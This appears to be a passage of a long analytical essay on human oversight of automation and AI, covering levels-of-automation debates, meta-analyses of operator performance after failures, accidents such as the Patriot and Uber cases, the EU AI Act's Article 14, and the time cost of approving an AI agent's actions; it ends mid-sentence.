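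The pump raises a difficulty for his proposal. With the simple trigger, the patient squeezes to release a set dose. With the more automated pump, the patient still chooses when to request a dose, but the machine sets the amount. The patient therefore has less control over the dose, so the old trade-off between control and automation remains for that decision. Similarly, the camera's user frames the picture while the camera sets the aperture. These products can combine high control with high automation partly because each has many functions, a point the Defense Science Board also made.

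Other cases support Shneiderman more directly. A pilot could hardly steer an unstable fighter without its computer. Shneiderman's own example is surgical robots, which let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. Automating one loop can increase a person's control over another, so a designer should not assume that adding automation always reduces the user's control.

He offers no way to measure either dimension, and calls objective measures an important research subject. Without them, two designers could place the same pump in different quadrants and have no way to tell which placement is right.

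### Was full autonomy Sheridan's goal?

Shneiderman says that the goal of computer autonomy was central to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. He adds that even the more refined four-stage model of 2000 implies that full automation is the goal.

Sheridan's own texts do not support Shneiderman's reading that level 10 was the aim. The official summary of the 1978 report says that Sheridan and Verplank emphasised human operator control, especially supervisory control of "semiautonomous systems". They did expect computers to take over more functions in time, but expecting this is different from aiming for it. The model of 2000 is even harder to reconcile with Shneiderman's reading, because it proposed a low level of automation for high-risk decisions in air traffic control.

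Shneiderman's argument about how others used the scale is stronger. He points to the six levels that the US Society of Automotive Engineers adopted for cars, which run from no automation to full autonomy. It is easy to read such a list as a series of steps towards full autonomy, whatever its makers intended. But this is evidence about how people read the scale, and Shneiderman himself quotes Sheridan's surprise at how seriously they had taken it.

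### Tools or teammates

The critics do not agree with one another either. Bradshaw and colleagues want machines to be "team players", whose actions people can observe, understand and predict. Shneiderman thinks it is a mistake to think of computers as teammates or partners, and names Johnson's work as an example. In his view, designers who stop doing so will make better use of what computers do unusually well.

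Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, reports that researchers still disagree over whether AI should be a tool or a teammate, and that critics fear describing AI as a teammate could lead people to lose oversight and control. He proposes that AI can be both a tool and a teammate. His framework treats a person and an AI system as a "joint cognitive system" whose performance depends on how well they work together, while people keep the leading role and the ultimate authority.

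This adds Billings's rule about command to the critics' ideas about cooperation. It also has the problem Inagaki found in the rejected take-off, where a pilot with ultimate authority might have too little time to use it. For many everyday systems, whether the machine is called a tool or a colleague probably matters less than the two camps suggest, because both want people to know what the machine is doing and to be able to redirect it. Bradshaw and colleagues also agree that only people bear responsibility for the outcome. The word matters more when a machine starts an action that nobody requested, which people might welcome from a colleague but not from a tool.

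### The defenders' replies

Dekker and Woods, and then Dekker and Erik Hollnagel in 2004, also criticised the concepts used to study automation. They called ideas such as situation awareness "folk models", everyday notions without a firm scientific basis. They worried that explanations based on these ideas may be circular. If an investigator's only evidence that a crew lost situation awareness is that it crashed, the loss cannot explain the crash.

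Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008. They pointed to many experiments on situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, which researchers measure through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings. They also argued that these concepts are distinct from performance, which answers the charge of circularity. An experimenter can pause a simulation, ask pilots where the other aircraft are, and then see how well they handle a failure. Pilots who answered badly might still cope well, so the idea that poor situation awareness explains poor performance can be tested and could turn out to be wrong.

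The reply is convincing about the concepts, at least where researchers measure them separately from the outcome. It is less convincing about the levels of automation, since someone can measure workload well and still doubt that a ten-step list helps anyone design a cockpit. The three also accused their critics of factual errors and of caricaturing the four-stage model as "abracadabra".

EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal issue in which specialists responded to a paper by David Kaber. Kaber noted several objections to levels of automation, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. In his response, Sheridan doubted the attempt to make a science of function allocation for system design.

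The Fitts list also has defenders, who consider it a good approximation because it is simple and applies widely. They note that Fitts's report had already identified some of the problems that Bainbridge later called ironies. The critics have also not removed the need to choose between person and machine. Even after an analysis of who can help whom in the valve example, an engineer still has to program the computer either to wait for the operator or to go ahead.

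### When a person must approve each action

Suppose a company's clerks prepare 30 payments an hour, and a manager who must approve each one has two minutes for it. The company then installs a computer that prepares 240 payments an hour. The manager must still approve each one but now has only 15 seconds for it. This arrangement is at level 5 on the ten-level scale, like any other in which the computer needs a person's approval, but the critics would say that the manager has a new job.

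Before keeping the approval step, a designer who took these objections seriously would check what the manager knows that the computer does not. If the manager knows that the company has quarrelled with a supplier, the approval step might stop a payment the computer would have made. If the manager sees only the figures the computer used and has no time to look further, approval adds little but delay. The designer would also let the manager correct a payment or ask for the original invoice, because a yes-or-no choice makes little use of what the manager knows about the problem.

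The company might still want a named person to approve everything so that someone is accountable for it. That is a separate purpose, and it is unfair to the manager if 15 seconds is too short to find a mistake.

Alternatively, the computer could make routine payments by itself and refer only unusual ones, such as large sums or payments to new suppliers. If it referred 12 payments an hour, the manager would have five minutes for each. The manager would no longer be in the loop for the other 228 but would have far more influence over the 12. This is better only if most of the costly mistakes are among the 12. A fraudster who learned the rules could keep every invoice small to avoid referral. The company could test both arrangements by planting false invoices among the real ones and counting how many the manager stops.

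## 2005–2020: Measuring what operators lose as automation increases

Planting false invoices would measure only how well one manager at one company catches mistakes. Designers wanted to know more generally how much routine performance improves as a machine takes over more of a job, and how much worse people cope when the machine fails. Endsley and Kiris had found in 1995 that people who kept more control over decisions lost less awareness of the situation. Some later experiments found no such effect, and most were too small to settle the question alone.

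In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments. They expected more automation to help people while it worked and leave them worse off when it failed. Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

### Pooling 18 experiments

Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch and colleagues counted a system as more automated if the computer did more of the work at one of the four stages, from acquiring information to carrying out a decision, or if it helped at a later stage. By this rule, a hospital computer that recommends a treatment is more automated than one that only offers a diagnosis. The rule doesn't determine which is more automated when one computer does a lot of the work at an early stage and another does a little at a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

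Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the four researchers worked with rank orders. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and people do significantly better with the most automated one but equally well with the other two. The systems then rank 1.5, 1.5 and 3 for performance. Kendall's tau, a measure that runs from −1 to +1, compares this order with the order of automation. Of the three possible pairs of systems, two are in the expected order and one is tied, which gives

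2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82

Onnasch and colleagues then averaged these values across the experiments.

| Measure | Average tau as automation increases | Experiments that went the expected way |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 | 12 of 16 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | −0.34 | 5 of 9 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 6 of 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 5 of 11 |

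The evidence is strongest for the benefit in routine work. The loss after a breakdown was statistically significant but came from only nine experiments. The result for awareness was barely significant, and the result for workload was not significant. In two experiments, people reported much more work with more automation, perhaps because they had to manage the machine as well as the task. Tau also shows only the direction of an effect, so a designer cannot learn from it whether people took one second longer to recover or lost control altogether.

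The awareness figure is also open to Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity, because Onnasch and colleagues counted some errors, such as following a computer's wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. The charge does not apply to studies that measure awareness separately. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), a defence of the field, cites a 2021 review by Endsley of 243 studies. Among those with objective measures of awareness, 89 percent found that it predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. Squaring this correlation suggests that awareness accounted for about a fifth of the variation in performance.

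### Analysing or choosing

The best-known finding of the meta-analysis is about the step from analysing information to choosing an action. In six of the experiments, some people had a computer that only helped them understand the situation, while others had one that also recommended or selected an action. Across this step, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

Onnasch and colleagues explain this by the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. An operator who chooses each action has to work out the state of the system first, and so has an up-to-date understanding of it when the computer stops. Operators can skip that work when the computer recommends an action.

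The figure of −0.90 is weak evidence because only two of the six experiments tested performance after a breakdown. Their values were −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Manzey had helped to run both. The explanation is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found, but two experiments from one group of researchers cannot establish a general boundary.

The meta-analysis also contradicts Sheridan's advice, drawn from earlier research, that intermediate levels of automation work best. Onnasch and colleagues found no level below which designers could add automation without operators losing something. They recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where their ability to take over manually is a serious concern.

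### Nuclear crews and a stuck valve

Most participants in these experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that these four gave no consistent result. Airline pilots did better in routine work as automation increased. Military personnel planning routes for drones, a task outside their expertise, did worse as it increased. Air traffic controllers were the only professionals who had to work without the automation after it failed, and the degree of automation did not affect how well they did so.

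Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning had worked for years with the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists the project's simulator studies of automation going back to 1997. Jamieson and Skraaning used data from one of these studies to test for the lumberjack effect in licensed nuclear crews working in a full-scale control room simulator.

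The crews carried out procedures on a plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. In the first half hour, they opened and closed 16 small pilot valves. One failed and left a relief valve stuck open, the same kind of fault that had started the accident at Three Mile Island. The crew could stop the leak by closing another valve in the same line. The experimenters then introduced a second disturbance. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief valves again, so crews had to deal with the fault repeatedly while other problems built up.

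In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported that more automation had no measurable effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. Awareness increased with automation, contrary to the prediction.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment was not a fair test. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation improved routine work while making failures harder to handle. With eight crews, it might also have missed a real difference. The operators themselves reported being more out of the loop as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed this result.

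In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. To answer the point about the number of crews, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no effect on response time or performance. They gave the operators' opinions less weight because those opinions could also have come from unfamiliarity with the automation or dislike of it.

### What counts as a failure

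The deepest disagreement is about what failed. In the pooled experiments the automation itself broke down, whereas in the nuclear simulator a valve broke, and the computer could not continue the procedure because the plant was not in the required state. Wickens and colleagues argue that a working computer that helps crews manage faults might well improve how they handle one, but that this would be weak evidence of how crews perform when the computer gives wrong advice.

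The two bodies of evidence differ in other ways too:

| | Most of the pooled experiments | The nuclear experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students with brief training | Licensed crews |
| Task | Simplified simulations, usually with two or three tasks at once | Plant procedures in a realistic control room |
| What failed | The automation | A valve, which stopped the automation from continuing |
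| Evidence of awareness | Questions about the current situation, questionnaires or errors | Ratings, after the scenario, of how important various plant readings had been |

The last difference matters because a crew could know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The nuclear finding on awareness is therefore weaker than the finding that performance did not differ, and it does not show that automation gave crews a better picture of the plant from moment to moment.

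Jamieson and Skraaning give a good reply on what counts as failure in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation events to argue against too narrow a definition. On a strict definition, the 737 MAX's software had not failed, because it followed its programming, but the pilots still had to deal with what it did. A theory limited to computers that break would leave out many of the emergencies that worry operators most.

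Neither side has shown whether the effect generally holds among professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that its application to complex workplaces remains an open question. Results from nuclear simulators also conflict. In one experiment with paper and computerised emergency procedures, higher automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered awareness. Designers have more reason to test their own system with its real operators than to rely on either side's average result.

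### Endsley's automation conundrum

In 2017, Endsley stated the problem more precisely and called it the automation conundrum. She argued that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and to take over successfully, even though taking over is the task left to them.

The conundrum does not imply that better automation makes accidents more common. The accident rate depends on how often the automation fails and on how often people then fail to recover:

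accidents per hour = failures per hour × share of failures that people do not recover from

If a system fails once in 1,000 hours and operators cannot recover from 10 percent of failures, there is one accident every 10,000 hours. If engineers then make failures ten times rarer but operators mishandle half of them, there is one accident every 20,000 hours. Accidents halve even though operators are five times as likely to mishandle a failure. Endsley's argument is a criticism of designers who improve the automation but still count on operators to recover from 90 percent of its failures.

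Experiments may understate how badly people handle the rare failures of very reliable machines. Most experiments present several failures in one session, and people detect later failures better than the first. A pilot or plant operator may encounter a particular failure once in a career.

### Patriot crews in Iraq

Patriot is an American air defence system whose computer tracks and classifies approaching aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot.

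The people in the loop when the Tornado was shot down followed their rules of engagement but lacked a good way to question the computer. The British board of inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The US Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

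John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, particularly emphasised training. A crew that has only practised carrying out the computer's recommendations cannot use its authority well, even when the system waits for approval. The case supports the idea that choosing matters more than approving, but it cannot prove it, because short warning times, poor communications and the missing identification signal all contributed, and nobody knows how a more involved crew would have performed.

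### Drivers who supervise

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, compares adaptive cruise control, which controls only a car's speed and distance from the car ahead, with highly automated driving, which also steers. When drivers did other tasks, they had less awareness with either system than in manual driving. Drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to watch the road to steer, but drivers whose cars also steer can give that attention to something else.

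In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but she had been looking at her phone. US investigators blamed the operator's failure to watch the road and criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its operators.

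*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. Some studies found that it left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more. These findings do not suggest that every supervising driver stops paying attention, so a company that relies on supervision would need to measure what its own drivers do.

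### Sharing the wheel or trading it

Sheridan's distinction between sharing a task and trading it has become a subject of dispute in driving. When car and driver share control, both steer at once through the same wheel. The car gently turns the wheel towards its intended path, and the driver can feel this and either follow or resist.

A simple version treats the car's effort as a spring:

torque on the wheel = stiffness × (the car's intended wheel angle − the actual angle)

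Suppose a car's automation tries to turn the steering wheel 10 degrees while the driver tries to hold it straight. At a stiffness of 0.2 newton-metres per degree, the driver can easily resist the resulting 2 newton-metres. Raising the stiffness to 2 newton-metres per degree increases this to 20 newton-metres, which is hard to resist. The engineer who sets the stiffness therefore decides how much authority the driver has in practice.

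David Abbink and Joost de Winter of Delft University of Technology have debated shared and traded control for years. Abbink favours shared control because drivers stay active and feel what the car is about to do, so there is no sudden handover. De Winter favours traded control because drivers gain little from having to steer along with a car that steers well enough, and may still stop checking if they trust its guidance.

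They did agree in 2022 that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. A driver can contribute little on an empty motorway, but on a busier road may notice something the car has missed. However, shared control removes much of the relief that people buy automation for, because the driver can never stop driving.

### The price of staying involved

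Involving operators is a promising remedy, but the experiments support it only when operators do some of the thinking. If the generation effect is the right explanation, an operator who only clicks "approve" has produced nothing that would help after a breakdown. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke similarly argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI meant to support decisions often automates them instead, leaving the person as a passive supervisor.

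A design can help people with information and still leave the choice to them. Hall et al. (2023) tested computer-based procedures for nuclear operators and found some performance benefits when the procedures displayed plant indicators but did not contain the controls. This fits the boundary between analysing and choosing, though only some of their predictions held. Slides that the National Academies published in 2021 also recommend automation that supports diagnosis instead of decisions, but warn that this reduces the benefits of automation as well as the harm from its failures. They also suggest transparency, which means showing operators what the automation is doing and why.

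Giving some decisions back to operators would not always make their jobs noticeably harder, and the effect on workload is less certain than designers often assume. More automation reduced the workload people reported in only half of the 12 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled. There is better evidence that giving decisions back would worsen routine performance.

However, average workload can hide brief peaks when an operator has too many decisions to make in the time available. Suppose an air defence operator needs 15 seconds to judge each approaching missile and has one minute to respond after it appears. One operator can judge four missiles that appear together. If 12 appear together, the commander needs three operators or must let the computer decide on the other eight.

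## 2016–2026: Human oversight becomes a legal duty for AI systems

Over the past decade, governments have made human review a standard safeguard when officials, doctors and office workers use artificial intelligence (AI), even though there may be too few people to review every decision. A commander with too few operators must let the computer decide about some of the missiles. A benefits office with too few caseworkers faces the same problem at a slower pace, and its staff usually have much less training in when to distrust a computer.

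Ben Green's 2022 survey covered 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds the same idea in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in new US state legislation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists requirements for human oversight.

The people these rules cover differ from the pilots Billings had in mind. A pilot trains on one type of aircraft, sees the result of most actions within seconds, and is on board if something goes wrong. A recruiter who uses AI to rank applicants may have had an afternoon's training and will never learn how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

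### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act, which covers human oversight, applies to "high-risk" systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, these include AI for critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies a system, from the deployer, which uses it, such as a hospital that buys a program to find tumours on scans.

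The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online edition, gives the current text. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

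- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

The hospital's radiologist would need to know, for example, that the program does badly on scans from older machines, what a score of 0.7 means, and how to record a different diagnosis. Another provision, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

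None of the listed powers requires a human decision before the machine acts. A computer at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which waits for approval, could comply. So could one at level 7, which acts and then informs the human, as long as someone can still step in or reverse the result. Most of Article 14 therefore requires only a person on the loop. Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025) use the terms in much the same way in *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 58 papers, associating oversight with "human-on-the-loop" and keeping "human-in-the-loop" for people who take an active part in the decision.

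### Old requirements in new words

Most of these powers have a close relative in Billings's principles for airliners or in Sheridan's analysis of supervisors and of human-centred automation.

| Article 14 | Closest earlier requirement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Billings: pilots must be able to monitor automation, which must be predictable and comprehensible | Article 14 does not require predictable behaviour |
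| Remain aware of automation bias | Sheridan's seventh meaning, helping the operator to trust the automation, and his objection that too much or too little trust causes problems | Article 14 mentions only too much trust |
| Interpret the output | Billings: automation must be informative and able to explain its actions | Little |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Billings: the pilot must be in command; Sheridan's fourth meaning, final authority | An official can often reverse a decision, but a pilot cannot undo a manoeuvre |
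| Intervene or stop the system | Intervening, one of the supervisor's functions in Sheridan's account | The system must stop in a safe state |
| Have two people check a biometric identification | None | |

The clause on automation bias has only a partial precedent, because it concerns what overseers know about their own weaknesses. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had found complacency when people had several tasks to do at once, and knowing about complacency doesn't reduce their workload. A radiologist with 100 scans to read before lunch may know about automation bias and still have no time to resist it.

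The stop button suits some systems better than others. An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, so its pilots need a way to take over instead. A benefits office can stop its computer, but people may then go without money until someone processes their claims by hand. Stopping a system also leaves its earlier decisions in place, so overseers need the power to reverse them. If a program screens 600 job applications an hour and the overseer notices a fault after 20 minutes, 200 applicants may already have wrong results.

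Article 14 omits three of Billings's requirements. He wanted the person in command to take an active part in the operation, the automation to monitor the person, and each to know the other's intentions. The first omission is probably the most important, given the evidence that people understand a situation better when they have to choose an action themselves. Article 14 allows a recruiter to read the computer's ranking before opening any application. Recruiters who made their own shortlist first would have more to check the ranking against, but the Act does not require this.

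### Two people for a face match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a wanted person's face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This makes human decision a required step, so the people are fully in the loop.

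The benefit of a second check depends on how independent it is. Suppose the software produces 1,000 false matches and each reviewer wrongly accepts 100 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10

But suppose 80 of the 1,000 are such close lookalikes that they fool everyone, and each reviewer also accepts 20 of the others by chance. Each reviewer still accepts 100, but both accept the same 80 or so. The second reviewer therefore removes a fifth of the errors the first one missed, instead of nine-tenths. A reviewer who already knows that a colleague has confirmed the match may remove even fewer.

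The word "separately" is presumably meant to guard against that last problem. However, Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both reviewers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. They may therefore have the same training, workload and understanding of the situation.

The rule also has a large exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

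### When the duty begins

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them a few days before that date. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which according to the National Law Review include those for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure
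- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Standards matter for a rule as general as Article 14 because providers must make systems that people can "effectively" oversee, and they need to know what counts as effective.

The Act will cover high-risk systems introduced before these dates only if their design changes significantly, and a provider can keep selling units of an unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore use an old recruitment program for years without meeting Article 14, but a public employment office would have to meet it by the 2030 deadline.

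The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems, so the change mainly affects other staff.

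The duty applies only indirectly to some of the older fields of automation. For machinery, the Commission must write the relevant requirements into separate product rules, which must apply by August 2028. For civil aviation, where Billings developed his principles, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components. The Commission may also limit parts of the Act, including Article 14, for other products whose own safety law protects people at least as well.

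### Taking the blame

Billings had argued that pilots must have command because they bear responsibility. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, described how people can instead bear responsibility for systems they barely control. Elish posted a first version of the argument in April 2016. The published version, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

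One of her cases is Three Mile Island. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error. The presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures, although it also found systemic problems. The operators had cut back the emergency cooling because the instruments misled them. Elish adds that a filter had been clogging for weeks and that managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to deal with it. Public accounts focused on the last people to touch the controls and largely left out designers, managers and regulators.

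She also discusses the Uber crash in Tempe, after which the safety driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter. This case is less clear because the driver had been looking at her phone, but Uber had given her the job of passively monitoring the car. An operator can deserve some of the blame and still receive more than a fair share. Elish's concept describes this risk but doesn't provide a way to work out the fair share, so each case still requires establishing what the operator could see, how much time there was and what the operator could have done.

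Article 14 could reduce this problem or make it worse. An overseer who understands the system, has time to check it and can override it has real control, and it is fairer to hold such a person responsible. But an employer could also give a clerk an override button and 15 seconds a case, then blame the clerk when something goes wrong. The Act, however, places its duties on companies and public bodies, which must design for oversight and choose capable overseers. The clerk could reasonably reply that the employer had not provided the support Article 26 requires.

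### Does oversight excuse bad tools?

Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people could not perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that such policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer complaints about a tool by pointing out that a person reviews its decisions. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that oversight policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

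The second criticism depends on what the agency would otherwise have done. Suppose it can buy a program that is wrong in 4 percent of cases or a cheaper one that is wrong in 10 percent, and it chooses the cheaper one because its staff will review every decision. The reviewers must then catch 60 percent of the errors to match the better program without review. In the engine-monitoring experiment that Gawron described, people watching an automatic routine caught less than 40 percent of malfunctions. If the agency's reviewers caught 40 percent of the errors, 6 percent of its decisions would still be wrong, and the promise of oversight would have left the public worse off. If the agency would have bought the cheaper program anyway, even poor reviewers would help, provided they did not overturn too many correct decisions.

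The law can also reward an agency or company for adding a person in name only. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A proposed directive on liability for AI, which the EU later withdrew, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Under such rules, a bank could gain more from having an employee click "confirm" than from having the employee read the file.

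Defenders of oversight can point to Article 14, which directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. On this reading, oversight is a last layer of protection, and a provider can't use it to make up for a bad program. Practitioners take a similar view in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They do not regard oversight as a catch-all, and say it depends on overseers having enough AI literacy, training and authority to recognise when something is wrong.

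These replies work well against the claim that the Act lets oversight replace everything else. They answer Green's first criticism less well, since training and authority may not be enough. Recital 73 suggests a further remedy: systems should include mechanisms that guide overseers on whether, when and how to intervene. Inagaki's "Go" and "Abort" displays did something similar for pilots. But if the guidance comes from the same model and data as the decision, it may be wrong in the same cases. A useful warning needs some independent information, like the radar picture that Billings wanted for a computer steering an airliner through fog.

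### Whether there is a loop at all

Wilson and colleagues call the casual use of "human in the loop" *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing. They trace the loop back to Sheridan's diagrams, in which information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machinery. A person who supervises the controller is in a real loop. Systems that make decisions about people usually lack the return path, because they take information from many sources but nobody routinely sends the outcome back to those sources.

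They also distinguish two everyday meanings of "in the loop". When colleagues keep someone in the loop, they only pass on information and normally expect no action. In a control loop, the person or machine that receives the information is supposed to act on it. The phrase can therefore suggest control when a person only receives copies of decisions.

Their point about missing feedback is strong for many systems, but it concerns how organisations run them. A hospital can tell its radiologists which patients were later found to have tumours. A bank can see which borrowers failed to repay, although it will not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. With such feedback, an overseer can gradually learn when to distrust the computer. Without it, a recruiter may be no better at spotting a bad ranking after ten years of approving them than in the first week.

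The missing path also changes the objection that people are too slow to be in the loop. Sheridan's limit of one hertz applies to a person who must correct a changing process before it goes out of control. Loan applications do not become unstable when someone reads them slowly. A loan officer is limited by capacity, which is the working time available divided by the time each case needs. An employer can increase capacity by hiring more people, but extra pilots could not stabilise an unstable fighter by hand.

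Wilson and colleagues accept one kind of loop in AI, in which people's corrections train a system to improve. They note that these loops do not provide oversight, and that the decision systems now in use mostly apply what they learned earlier. They advise anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" to find out whether it refers to training or to decisions and, if to decisions, what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. The advice is sensible, but their argument is about language, and they do not measure how common humanwashing is. They propose surveys and workplace observation to find out how often people who are supposed to oversee AI override it.

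### Person, machine or both

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues used a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies to test whether people and AI perform better together than either does alone, as might be expected if they have different strengths. As Wilson and colleagues summarise the results, the combinations on average performed significantly worse than the better of the human and the AI alone. Performance fell in decision tasks, the kind most oversight rules cover, and rose in tasks where people created something.

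This comparison is demanding. If a doctor is right 80 percent of the time, a program 90 percent and the two together 85 percent, the program has helped the doctor, but the patients would have done better with the program alone. The finding counts against the assumption that adding a human always makes a machine more accurate, but it does not show that people do worse with AI than without it.

People and AI together did better than either alone, except where the AI was better than people to begin with. In those cases, the combination did worse than the AI alone. This is likely because people who are more accurate than the AI can tell when to ignore it, while less accurate people sometimes overrule it when it is right.

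Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to worse outcomes does not follow from these results. Suppose a doctor who is right 80 percent of the time works with a program that is right 70 percent of the time, and together they reach 84 percent. A new program is right 95 percent of the time, and the doctor and the new program together reach 90 percent. The pair used to be 4 points ahead of the doctor alone and is now 5 points behind the program alone. This fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, but patients are better off because the pair's accuracy has risen from 84 to 90 percent.

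Better AI weakens the case for oversight as a way to improve average accuracy, since the AI will more often be more accurate than the person checking it. The meta-analysis, published in 2024, covers only earlier AI systems, and many have improved a great deal since. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a reviewer who wrongly overturns ten minor decisions and stops one disastrous decision lowers the average but may still be worth having. People may also want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may want an official to hear the case and explain the result, and the official needs enough time and authority to do both.

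### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. An agent that repairs software might edit a file, run a test, read the error message and edit again. This is a closed loop in Sheridan's sense, so Wilson and colleagues' objection to the word "loop" does not apply. The user can approve each step, as at level 5, or watch while the agent runs.

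Suppose the agent needs four seconds for each action. That is 0.25 hertz, well within Sheridan's limit for a person in a control loop. But the user has to read and understand each proposal, which takes longer than correcting a drifting car. These invented figures compare three ways of working if proper reading takes 20 seconds:

| Arrangement | Time per action | Actions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The user reads every action | 4 + 20 = 24 seconds | 150 |
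| The user approves every action after a one-second glance | 4 + 1 = 5 seconds | 720 |
| The user reads only the riskiest 5 percent | 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5 seconds on average | 720 |

Carefully approving every action makes the agent six times slower than it would be alone, which gives the user a strong reason to start glancing. The second and third arrangements are equally fast. As with the manager who approved payments, the user has more influence by reading 36 actions properly than by glancing at 720, provided the 36 are the risky ones, such as deleting data or sending money. Reading only those would miss harm that builds up from many small edits that look harmless.

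The user could also inspect actions at random. Someone who checks one action in ten has only a 10 percent chance of seeing a single bad one. If the agent makes the same mistake 20 times, the chance of seeing it at least once is

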